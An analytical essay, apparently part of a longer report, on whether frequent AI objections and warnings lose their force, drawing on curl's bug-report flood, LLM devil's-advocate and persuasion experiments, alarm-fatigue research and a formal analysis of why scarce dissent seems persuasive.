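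The curl project refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, which the team found a great relief, Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The flood of reports then resumed, and in one stretch of October the team received about ten a day, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Two days after that letter, under a policy set out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. Only high-severity and critical reports stay private. More than 90% of past submissions were below high severity, so the private channel should now carry far fewer reports, most of them serious.

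There is little sign that the maintainers stopped responding to serious reports. On 15 September, during the flood of reports, someone at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. This is only one case, and the report included an excellent reproducer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent reports wear out all attention.

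Severity has become the main problem. On 5 November, Anthropic's automated scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

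The precision of this batch is either 11% or 91%, depending on whether a correct report has to describe a vulnerability or just a real problem. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The 11% is low partly because the maintainers had stopped counting very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. Stenberg adds that the problems were more theoretical than the ones users report, and that some are unlikely to cause trouble in real use. The reports were mostly true but overstated how serious the problems were.

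Stenberg wrote that if the findings stay this trivial, curl could reasonably reconsider taking part. Withdrawing would spare the maintainers a lot of work, but they might miss a report that matters. Anthropic had used the same scanner to find the dangerous flaw in September.

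## AI devil's advocates and persuaders in experiments

Nobody knows how the programmers in code review would have responded to fewer AI objections, or to none. Experiments can answer that kind of question because researchers decide who gets the objections. In some experiments, a language model disagreed with a group, and in others it argued with one person. Most lasted no more than two hours, so they are better evidence of whether people heed an AI's objections at all than of whether people tire of them.

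In an early experiment in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate to groups making decisions with an AI's help. Lee, Kim and colleagues built on that work in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), citing it when they warn that such systems often interrupt at the wrong moment, with counterarguments too general to challenge anyone.

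### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

Lee and colleagues divided 48 Korean participants into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In a text chat, the group had 20 minutes to pick an employee to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed risky. (Everyone received the same pay in the end.)

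Each group did one task without AI and one with it. The AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages, usually as a gentle question, and a separate check stopped it from repeating itself. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 without the AI to 5.0 with it, and seniors' rose from 5.7 to 6.2. Juniors and seniors were both more satisfied with how the group had worked together. One junior felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

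Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report on 96 participants in 24 groups. Half of the groups had the same kind of AI as before. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, so juniors could disagree without being identified. These are the juniors' average scores:

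| | No AI (all 24 juniors) | AI counterarguments (12 juniors) | Counterarguments plus relayed messages (12 juniors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Relaying messages was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. Lee and colleagues conclude that it still increased juniors' participation. The evidence is weak, because juniors typed more characters without sending more messages, and the increase in characters was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

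The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the AI's own counterarguments hurt nobody, but when the AI relayed a junior's counterargument, the junior had to watch the group dismiss it.

The 2026 paper probably includes the 2025 sessions, so it isn't independent confirmation of the benefits of counterarguments. The juniors' safety scores with counterarguments match to two decimal places, and some of the same interview remarks appear in both papers.

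The AI's objections also probably had little force. Across all conditions, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and the 2025 paper concludes that the AI worked mainly by changing the atmosphere, not through the content of its arguments. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether any decision improved. Higher satisfaction could even be a bad sign if group members feel they have considered alternatives that they only let the AI mention.

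Seniors also complained that the AI didn't hold a clear position but shifted with the group's consensus. The role requires this shift, because a devil's advocate has to start criticising option B if the group moves to it from option A. It may look to the group much like the wavering actors in the colour experiment, who had little influence. An adviser that objects only when it finds a flaw can keep its view when the principal's changes.

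### Whether the AI was worth the effort

Some participants doubted that the AI was worth having. One junior told Lee and colleagues in 2025 that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group should decide without the AI, because "it's better to use less energy". Participants' ratings of their workload rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 7 with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

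A senior in the same experiment at first found the AI useful as a trigger for thinking, but later "kind of tended to ignore it". People in the 2026 data sent roughly 15 messages each per task, so a group would have seen about seven counterarguments. If this senior's memory is right, the AI's objections began to lose force for at least one person after only a few. One remark isn't enough to tell how common this was, or whether the cause was habituation, overload or a low opinion of the AI's arguments.

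Lee and colleagues propose a model of how this could develop over a longer period. In their model, a moderate amount of challenge makes people think more critically, which improves their decisions. They are then more satisfied and keep using the AI, which leads to more critical thinking. Too much challenge overloads people and strains relations in the group, so they become less satisfied, use the AI less and make worse decisions.

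Habituation means people gradually stop noticing the AI, but in the model's bad case they choose to stop using it. Many programmers made a similar choice when they turned off permission prompts. But Lee and colleagues say that their model is theoretical and that nobody has validated it. Their experiments can't validate it because the AI always posted at the same rate. To find when challenge becomes excessive, they would have to compare groups that got a counterargument every four, eight and sixteen messages, then let them choose whether to keep the AI for another task. Their results also fit the model's first steps poorly, since satisfaction rose without evidence of better decisions.

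### An AI with a threshold for speaking

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 three-person groups to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. Everyone knew the ratings for four attributes, and each member alone knew those for two more. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and groups could find the best one only by pooling what they knew, as in the hiring experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

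In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the discussion. It knew neither the ratings nor the right answer, apart from what people wrote in the chat. After each new message, a language model gave a score from 0 to 100 to three possible interventions, according to how helpful each would be at that moment:

- a summary of the discussion so far
- a nudge to someone who had contributed little
- a devil's advocate message in favour of a rival candidate

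The AI intervened only if the highest score was above 70. It was instructed to give devil's advocate a higher score when the group was agreeing quickly without exploring alternatives, and a lower score when people already disagreed, the discussion had only just begun, or the AI had played devil's advocate within about the last five messages. If someone posted while the AI was composing its message, the system discarded the draft and assessed the conversation again. The AI wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each member privately in others.

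Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether the AI wrote to the group or to individuals. The gain is large, but the estimate is imprecise. If the true success rate without AI is 32.6%, the margin of error for the rate with AI runs from about 38% to 73%. In an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, which Córdova and colleagues cite, an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions.

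The result is weak evidence about devil's advocacy, because no group had an AI that only played devil's advocate. The summaries may well have produced most of the result. The AI was instructed to count, in its summaries, the exceptional ratings that people had mentioned for each candidate. The right candidate was the one with the most, so a summary gave the group a running tally of what it needed to know. Nearly every participant saw at least one summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants when the AI wrote privately and 76% when it wrote to the whole group, yet both kinds of group were right equally often.

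The AI sent devil's advocate messages to groups that were agreeing too fast, and those groups might have done worse even without the messages. Comparing them with the groups that saw no message therefore wouldn't show what effect the messages had.

The AI also made groups agree more, even though it was partly meant to disrupt agreement. Groups with an AI exchanged nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement on a candidate, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last holdout.

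The threshold of 70 is the most interesting feature for an AI adviser, but the experiment didn't compare it with others, such as 40 or 90. Córdova and colleagues used pilot conversations to help choose it, so that the AI would nudge silent members without interrupting productive exchanges. An AI that spoke twice as often might have done better or worse. The median discussion lasted 7.7 minutes, so participants would have had little time to tire of even a talkative AI.

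### Ten questions with the same persuader

Only a few experiments have tracked how an AI's influence changes as it keeps arguing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants answer ten two-choice quiz questions. On each question, a chat partner tried to persuade them to pick an answer that the researchers had randomly chosen to be right or wrong. The partner was either another person or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants didn't know which. Participants earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

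People gave the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders from the first experiment and lost nearly all of that lead. The human persuaders were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness or boredom with the quiz probably doesn't explain the decline.

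Most of the decline came from questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. On those, agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. When Claude argued for the right answer, agreement fell by 0.45 points per question, which wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek's figure was almost the same (0.43), so a slight decline for correct arguments is quite possible.

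This looks like a cry-wolf effect. Liu and colleagues picked out cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the AI argued for the wrong one, and so had presumably noticed the AI's mistake. Afterwards, people's agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. In similar cases with human persuaders, agreement with the humans hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

The humans argued for wrong answers just as often as the AIs, but people forgave them, possibly because the AIs sounded more certain. The AIs used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident speakers lost more credibility when they turned out to be wrong. If that is the reason, a purchasing manager may more easily forgive a mistaken objection from an adviser who called the problem possible instead of certain.

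Repetition may also have contributed. In conversations coded by a language model, the typical AI's messages had about five repetitive features of grammar or rhetoric, compared with three in the typical human's. People may have come to recognise the AI's style and discount it, which would be closer to habituation. However, the AI's word choice didn't become repetitive any faster than the humans', and the experiment didn't vary style separately from accuracy.

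An adviser that was wrong half the time would be unusually bad at a task with two possible answers, since random guessing would do as well. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can learn to discount a poor adviser, but provides much less evidence that they would tire of a good one.

### Why one session cannot settle the question

A decline within one session may not last, since responses to security warnings recovered overnight in the brain-scan study. People who had grown sceptical of Claude by the tenth question might have listened again a day later, or they might have remembered its mistakes. The quiz results don't show which would have happened, and the two would call for different remedies.

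The opposite error is also possible, because half an hour may be too short to show a decline as slow as the one at the Seoul hospital. People in an experiment are meeting the AI for the first time, when its objections are newest to them. They usually can't switch it off, and they don't find out months later which objections were right, as a manager would if a contract went wrong.

Even a clear decline in persuasion can have causes other than habituation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked changes of opinion during long conversations between people and a language model. Both changed their positions less and less, and mostly stopped changing them from the 21st turn onwards. In a conversation about one topic, the best arguments may come early, and someone they have already persuaded has less reason to change position again. A manager considers a new contract each time, so the same decline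 may not occur.

Researchers have also measured whether the effect of an AI's arguments lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points at follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. These results show how long the effect of one argument lasts, not whether the next argument works as well. Durability hardly matters for an adviser on contracts, since an objection is no longer needed once the manager has dealt with that contract.

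### Arguments spread over weeks

A few studies have lasted long enough to come closer to testing whether frequent AI objections lose their force. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to a language model once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation. At the start of each conversation, the model received hidden instructions to point out any fallacies in the person's arguments. Afterwards, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

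This is close to an adviser that keeps objecting, but the paper presents the data without reporting whether opinions changed less in later weeks. Other researchers could look for a trend in the public data, but they would have to account for dropout, since 2,644 people registered and only 814 completed all four conversations. If those who disliked being corrected left early, the remaining participants would make people seem more tolerant of objections than they are. A falling trend would also be hard to interpret, because participants discussed the same topic every time.

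Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

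The covert arguments moved people's views by only 0.034 standard deviations on average. At the end of the experiment, some of the people whose chatbot had been neutral talked once with an AI that openly argued against their view, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear rise or fall in the effect of the covert arguments. People whose earlier conversations seemed to offer more openings for the topic received an average of 1.87 arguments, against 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

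The experiment is better evidence that rare, gentle arguments do little than that frequent ones lose their force. Two arguments in eight weeks are far too few to tire anyone, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the topic. The arguments were also brief asides, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

The experiment offers some support for one part of Lee and colleagues' model. Even this small amount of arguing made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, by 0.11 standard deviations, although they didn't use it any less during the experiment. They also rated it as more biased and more inclined to persuade. The perceived bias may have bothered them more than the disagreement did, and a manager who had asked for objections might not mind them.

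Velez and colleagues nearly measured how earlier arguments affect later ones, but they gave the open conversation about basic income only to people whose chatbot had been neutral. People who had received eight weeks of covert arguments talked about autumn instead. If some of them had also had the open conversation, the researchers could have compared its effect on people used to the AI's arguments with its effect on people new to them. To test this with an AI adviser, researchers could give some managers objections for months and others none, then show both groups the same objection to the same flawed contract.

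## Where the cases agree and differ, and whether scarcity gives dissent its force

The table puts the main cases side by side. Researchers counted different things as correct, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What people received again and again | How much of it was correct | Could they check it? | Did the response fall? | Likeliest cause of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor alarms | About 11% of rhythm alarms | Yes, at the bedside | Yes, nurses came later after many needless alarms | Cry-wolf effect for that patient, or workload |
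| Prescribing alerts and reminders | Unclear, many irrelevant | Yes, but it took time | Lower where there were more reminders, mixed over time | Overload |
| Refinery alarms in an emergency | Probably many | Not at that speed | Operators missed the main fault | Overload |
| Tornado warnings | About 25% | Hardly | Studies disagree | Cry-wolf effect, if any |
| Air traffic conflict alerts | 53% | Yes, on radar | No sign of it | |
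| App permission warnings | All accurate, about a third showed a risky app | Yes, by reading them | Yes | Habituation |
| Two actors calling blue slides green | None | Yes, by looking | Not measured over time | |
| AI Consult's red alerts | About 92% gave safe, appropriate advice | Yes, in minutes | No, it rose during a coaching campaign | |
| AI comments on code | Unclear | Yes | Not measured over time | |
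| Bug reports to curl | 5%, later about 15% | Yes, in hours or days | No sign of it for serious reports | |
| An AI's arguments in a quiz | 50% | Partly | Yes, mainly for wrong answers | Cry-wolf effect |

Correct alarms also differ in the response they require. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, only two of the six kinds of heart-rhythm alarm that Drew and colleagues checked undoubtedly need immediate attention when they are true. It is less clear what a clinician should do about the other four.

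The frequency of warnings doesn't explain why people kept responding in some cases and responded less in others. Kenyan clinicians heeded more of their frequent red alerts as the weeks went by, while tornado warnings may have lost some force even though they were rare. Accuracy explains the difference a little better, but air traffic controllers kept responding to alerts when about half were false, and students heeded the app warnings less and less although the warnings were accurate.

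Being able to check seems to matter more. Controllers could look at the radar, clinicians could look at the patient again, and curl's maintainers could run the code. The app warnings are an exception, because students could have checked one by reading it for a few seconds. But the students were installing apps for a study, while the controllers, clinicians and maintainers were responsible for the consequences. With so few cases, we can't tell whether the chance to check or the responsibility kept people attentive. Researchers also tend to study warnings that somebody already suspects of failing, so the table is a poor guide to how common such failures are.

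### What a reason adds to a warning

People can judge an alarm only by its record, because it gives no reason. An objection comes with a reason, which can be good even if the adviser has often been wrong. If people will accept a good reason from a source they distrust, an objection doesn't depend on its source's record the way an alarm does.

People do accept a strong argument from a less credible speaker when they care about the outcome. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, describe a 1981 experiment in which students listened to a case for compulsory final exams at their university. Some heard that the exams would start soon, and others that they would start in ten years. The speaker was supposedly either a Princeton professor or a high-school student. When the exams would affect the students, strong arguments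 persuaded them more than weak ones, and it made no difference who the speaker was. When the exams were ten years away, the speaker mattered more than the arguments.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found much the same with written messages. People who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the writer. People who didn't expect to discuss it were influenced by the writer's likability, regardless of the number of arguments.

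A purchasing manager with an unreliable adviser may well weigh its reasons for objecting when a contract is worth millions. For a small order, the manager will probably go by the adviser's reputation, as people do with an alarm.

However, the participants in these experiments heard or read the whole message. A manager can close the window after the first line and never see the reason, which is probably the main limit on how much giving reasons can help an adviser. A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who has dismissed an adviser this completely is unlikely to read even a good reason from it.

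### When the same argument comes back

Repeating an argument can make it more persuasive for a while. In a 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, 193 students listened to a case for more university funding one, three or five times, then rated their agreement and listed their thoughts. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the experiment, reports that agreement was highest after three hearings, while negative thoughts became less common and then more common. The number of arguments students remembered was almost unrelated to how far they changed their minds, so learning the message alone doesn't explain the change. The usual explanation is that a second or third hearing gives people time to see the point of an argument, and further hearings bore or annoy them into arguing back.

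This applies only loosely to an AI adviser, because the students heard one recording several times in a row, and an adviser seldom repeats an objection word for word to the same person about the same decision. Drug alerts sometimes do repeat this way, and doctors who rejected the first alert almost never accept the next.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether repetition makes people think harder. Cacioppo and Petty found in 1989 that students who heard a message three times distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than students who heard it once. In 2001, Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie found the opposite with a message about acid rain. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones on a first hearing, but the difference disappeared if they had heard the message before, even if it had only played in the background while they read about something else.

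Claypool and colleagues suspected the difference depended on how much people cared. They had students hear a taped case for compulsory exams once or three times. Some students believed their own university was considering the change, and the others believed high-school students had made the tape for a psychology experiment. Repetition made the quality of the arguments matter more to students with something at stake and less to the others. This experiment had only about 11 people in each of its eight conditions, and the result for the students with nothing at stake was borderline. But a second experiment also found that repetition reduced careful thought when little was at stake.

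Familiarity may signal that it is safe not to think hard. Claypool and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Reder and Ritter in which people practised particular types of arithmetic problem and then saw new problems that looked similar. Many tried to recall the answer when they should have worked it out. A manager who rejects a familiar type of objection on sight may be making the same mistake, most likely with contracts he or she doesn't much care about.

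The effect of repetition also depends on people's initial views. So and Song, in *Two faces of message repetition*, repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about limiting climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive to people who were already favourable, partly because they became easier to process. Among those who were unfavourable, it increased fatigue and made the messages less persuasive. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* concludes that campaigners should try something new with people who disagree, instead of repeating themselves.

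That is a problem for objections, because they go to people who were about to do something else. But a manager who chose to install the adviser may welcome objections in general and still dislike a particular one. The climate study doesn't show which attitude would matter more.

It is also unclear how quickly people tire of messages. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. People who saw them thought more about the message and resisted it more than people who saw unrelated advertisements, but they reported no more fatigue. Most of their reactions showed no trend over time, but anger rose steadily with further exposure. People might therefore keep reading an adviser's objections for some time while resenting them more and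 more.

Much of the evidence that people tire of repeated messages is weaker than this. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, point out that most studies of message fatigue survey people only once. A single survey can't show whether exposure causes fatigue or tired people just notice and remember more messages.

### What weak objections do to strong ones

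Research on drug advertisements suggests that an adviser with one serious objection may weaken the case by adding three minor ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) describes an experiment in which 804 Americans heard a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that listed minor side effects. People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe overall.

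Inattention doesn't explain this, because people who heard the full list remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard only the serious ones (3.2 on average, against 2.8). People who remembered more serious side effects also thought the drug more dangerous, but only in the group that heard the serious ones alone.

Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the items when they should add them up. Suppose a manager scores a missing liability cap at 9 out of 10 for seriousness and an outdated address at 1. Adding the scores gives 10, so the second flaw makes the contract slightly worse. Averaging them gives 5, so the second flaw makes the contract look much better. If the manager gives the cap a weight *w* and the address a weight of 1, the average is

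(9*w* + 1) / (*w* + 1)

which is 5 when the two count equally and 8.2 when the cap counts nine times as much.

This suggests making serious warnings look different from minor ones, which Sivanathan and Kakkar tested on an advertisement for a sleeping pill. When they printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people rated the drug as severely as if the minor ones hadn't been listed. Tiered drug alerts probably benefit from the same separation.

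The effect on people's judgments of severity was small, at 0.285 standard deviations across the experiments. In several of them, the shorter list did not directly change how attractive people found the drug. The effect is still a reason for an adviser to leave minor points out of a serious objection, or at least to keep them visibly separate.

A weak objection can also reasonably count in a contract's favour. If the manager knows that the adviser has read every clause and leads with the worst problem it finds, an objection about an outdated address is evidence that nothing more serious is wrong.

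Weak objections may have a longer-lasting effect too. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea that people can be "inoculated" against persuasion by meeting a weakened argument first. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested it on 168 students and four health beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale:

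| What students read before rating the belief | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| A strong attack on the belief | 9.94 |
| A refutation of two counterarguments, then an attack using the same two | 12.16 |
| A refutation of two counterarguments, then an attack using different ones | 9.96 |

The refutation protected students almost completely against the arguments it covered but not at all against new ones, though McGuire cites other studies in which it gave some protection against new arguments. The refutation also didn't strengthen the belief directly. Students who read a refutation but no attack held the belief slightly less firmly than students who read nothing.

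Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated an early version of the experiment with 679 Dutch students, who read the attack two to seven days after the refutation. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The refutation clearly protected a belief about investing in education, but any benefit for a belief about antibiotics could have been due to chance.

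Suppose the manager's adviser warns, on weak evidence, that a supplier is in financial trouble, and the manager finds the accounts in order. Three months later the adviser raises the same worry with much better evidence. The manager already has a rebuttal and may use it without checking the accounts again. This could happen after a single weak objection, even if the manager reads every objection in full. But the students read refutations written by someone else, about beliefs they had probably never heard anyone challenge. A manager's opinion of a supplier has usually been challenged before, so the effect may be smaller.

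### The argument from scarcity

The other case for expecting frequent AI objections to fail holds that dissent gets its force from being scarce:

1. Rare dissent is surprising, and surprising messages tell people more.
2. Someone who seldom dissents must have chosen this occasion for a reason.
3. Dissent costs the dissenter something, which shows that they mean it.

An AI that objects often and gives up nothing by doing so would have none of these advantages, so its objections would have no force, even if every one were correct.

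The premise about surprise rests on a confusion between how hard an objection is to predict and how much it tells the manager about the contract. In information theory, an event with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits of surprise. An objection therefore carries 6.6 bits if the adviser objects to one contract in 100, and one bit if it objects to one in two. This difference reflects only how predictable the objections are.

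What the manager learns depends on the hit rate *h* and the false-objection rate *f*:

odds of a flaw after an objection = odds before it × *h*/*f*

The adviser with 70% precision objects to 90% of flawed contracts and 2% of sound ones, so *h*/*f* is 45. If it suppressed half of its objections at random, it would object to 45% of flawed contracts and 1% of sound ones, and *h*/*f* would still be 45. Each objection would be rarer and more surprising but exactly as credible as before, and the manager would hear about only half as many flaws.

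The premise about choice is closer to the truth, but rarity is weak evidence that a colleague chooses their objections carefully. They may seldom object because they are timid, busy or bored, or because they read only one contract in 25. The manager can learn much from which contract the colleague objects to only if the colleague has looked at the others and found less to worry about. An AI adviser that reads every contract can meet that condition better than most people.

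A fixed quota doesn't guarantee well-chosen objections. An adviser limited to three objections a month will run out of them in a bad month and may use them on trivia in a good one. In Moscovici's colour experiment, the actors who dissented on every slide had more influence than those who dissented on two-thirds of them, so frequent dissent doesn't always look careless.

People also sometimes want more interruptions. One doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues asked for an alert whenever all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day keeping track of them. Such an alert would presumably go off often. Some doctors blamed their fatigue on a lack of relevant alerts, which forced them to search for information themselves. Their complaints were about the usefulness of alerts, which making them rarer would not improve.

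### What a cost can prove

The premise about cost is the strongest of the three. Suppose that objecting costs a colleague *C* in goodwill, and that the colleague values preventing a bad contract at *V*. If the colleague thinks the contract is flawed with probability *p*, objecting is worthwhile only when

*pV* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*V*

If *C* is a quarter of *V*, the manager can infer from an objection that the colleague puts the chance of a flaw above 25%. If objecting has no downside for the colleague, even a tiny suspicion is enough to prompt it, and the manager learns very little from the objection alone.

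But what a colleague stands to lose by objecting matters only because it sets a threshold for speaking up, and an adviser can have a threshold without risking anything. An AI that objects only when it puts the chance of a flaw above 25% gives the manager the same information as a colleague with that threshold. The manager can infer the colleague's threshold from what the colleague stands to lose, but has to learn the AI's from its record or take the developer's word for it.

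A colleague's willingness to object at a personal loss is also an imperfect guide to whether the contract is flawed. It shows what the colleague believes, but the colleague may be wrong or may have another reason to want the contract stopped. Someone with a friend at a rival supplier might gain 20 times what they lose by objecting, and would object at a 5% chance of a flaw. In Hollander's theory, high-status members lose less for the same dissent, so the same objection would be weaker evidence coming from them. The prospect of loss also silences people who are right. If the loss, *C*, rises to half of *V*, a colleague who sees a 40% chance of disaster will keep quiet.

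A proof can be easy for an honest sender to produce and still work, as long as it is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. The small programs that now accompany many of curl's bug reports are an example.

The cost could also fall on whoever sets the adviser's threshold. Suppose the vendor sets it, and earns $10 for each correct objection but pays $40 for each mistaken one. If *p* is the probability that an objection is correct, the vendor can expect to profit from it only when 10*p* > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 80%. The manager could infer from the contract that the threshold is high, much as one infers it when a colleague needs courage to object. The contract would require someone to judge fairly which objections were correct, and the vendor would have reason to dispute every case.

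### Three advisers

A thought experiment helps to separate scarcity from the things that usually come with it. Of the manager's 1,000 contracts, 50 are still seriously flawed. Suppose that another 250 have lesser flaws, such as an ambiguous delivery date, and that the other 700 are sound. Three advisers review them all:

| Adviser | Objections | Seriously flawed | Lesser flaw | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
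| Rare and random | 40 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Frequent and almost always right | 300 | 48 | 240 | 12 |
| Rare and selective | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 |

The random adviser and the selective adviser object equally rarely, so their objections are equally surprising. But a contract the random adviser objects to has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the same as any other contract, while one the selective adviser objects to has a 95% chance. A manager who knew their records would ignore the random adviser and listen to the selective one, a difference that scarcity can't explain.

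The frequent adviser is right 96% of the time, but only 16% of its objections concern a serious flaw. If the manager responds more to the selective adviser, that is because its objections identify the serious flaws, not because it objects less often. If the frequent adviser correctly labelled its 48 serious objections, it would still object 300 times, but the manager could give those 48 the same attention as the selective adviser's 40, and would catch ten more serious flaws.

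In ordinary life, people who rarely dissent are often selective too, which is probably why scarcity itself seems to give dissent its force. A judge who reads 3% of dissents aloud is presumably choosing the cases that matter most. If the judge chose them by lottery, dissents read aloud would be just as rare, but nobody would have a reason to take special notice of them.

### What is left for scarcity

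Scarcity still helps when attention is limited. If the manager has time for 100 objections and the frequent adviser doesn't label them by seriousness, reading 100 at random will turn up about 16 serious flaws. With the selective adviser, the manager can read all 40 objections and find 38 serious flaws, even though the frequent adviser detected more. If the frequent adviser labelled its objections reliably, the manager would read the 48 serious ones first and find more serious flaws than with the selective adviser.

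But labels work only if people notice them, and people may stop noticing a panel that is always full. Changing how objections look might reduce this loss of attention, as it did with the app warnings, but it can't give people more time to deal with them. It also might not prevent the growing anger that Skurka and Keating found.

Taking a personal risk to object also remains some evidence of sincerity. This evidence matters most when the manager can't check the objection and the adviser has no track record, as in the adviser's first month or in a decision that comes up once in a career. A respected colleague who risks a promotion to oppose a merger gives evidence of sincerity that an AI's objection can't match. Such a risk adds much less once an adviser has objected 200 times and the manager knows how those objections turned out.

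### Experiments that could separate the causes

None of the cases in the table varied scarcity, accuracy and attention separately. Wang and Baiocchi propose an experimental design, the "stepped double wedge", that would at least show how responses change with exposure. In their illustration, 20 people each make one decision in each of five periods. Some have an algorithm's advice throughout, some never have it, some start receiving it in one of the last four periods, and the rest start with it and lose it in one of those periods.

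In the fourth period, for example, researchers can measure the habituation effect by comparing people who have always had advice with people who are getting it for the first time. They can also compare people who have just lost the advice with people who never had any. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference in how well these two groups decide the "skilling effect".

A good adviser can teach people to avoid mistakes, as AI Consult apparently did. This skilling effect lowers the adviser's precision, because people make fewer mistakes for it to catch. If the manager then heeds fewer objections, that could be a reasonable response to the lower precision. Researchers could mistake it for fatigue unless they also study people whose advice has been withdrawn.

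A common, cheaper design shows or hides the advice at random for each decision, but it tends to underestimate fatigue because everyone gets regular breaks from the advice. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, people agree with an algorithm less after it makes mistakes. Suppose its advice is right 75% of the time, and agreement would fall by 20 percentage points if all of it were wrong. With advice on every decision, agreement eventually falls by 5 points and the share of correct decisions by 2.5 points. With advice on only half of their decisions, people see half as many mistakes, and the measured loss in correct decisions is only 1.25 points.

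That model describes the cry-wolf effect, since only mistakes reduce agreement. In a model of habituation, every piece of advice would reduce agreement. Wang and Baiocchi's equation for growing over-reliance would have this effect if the sign of its main term were reversed. Overload would depend on how many objections are waiting now, regardless of earlier ones.

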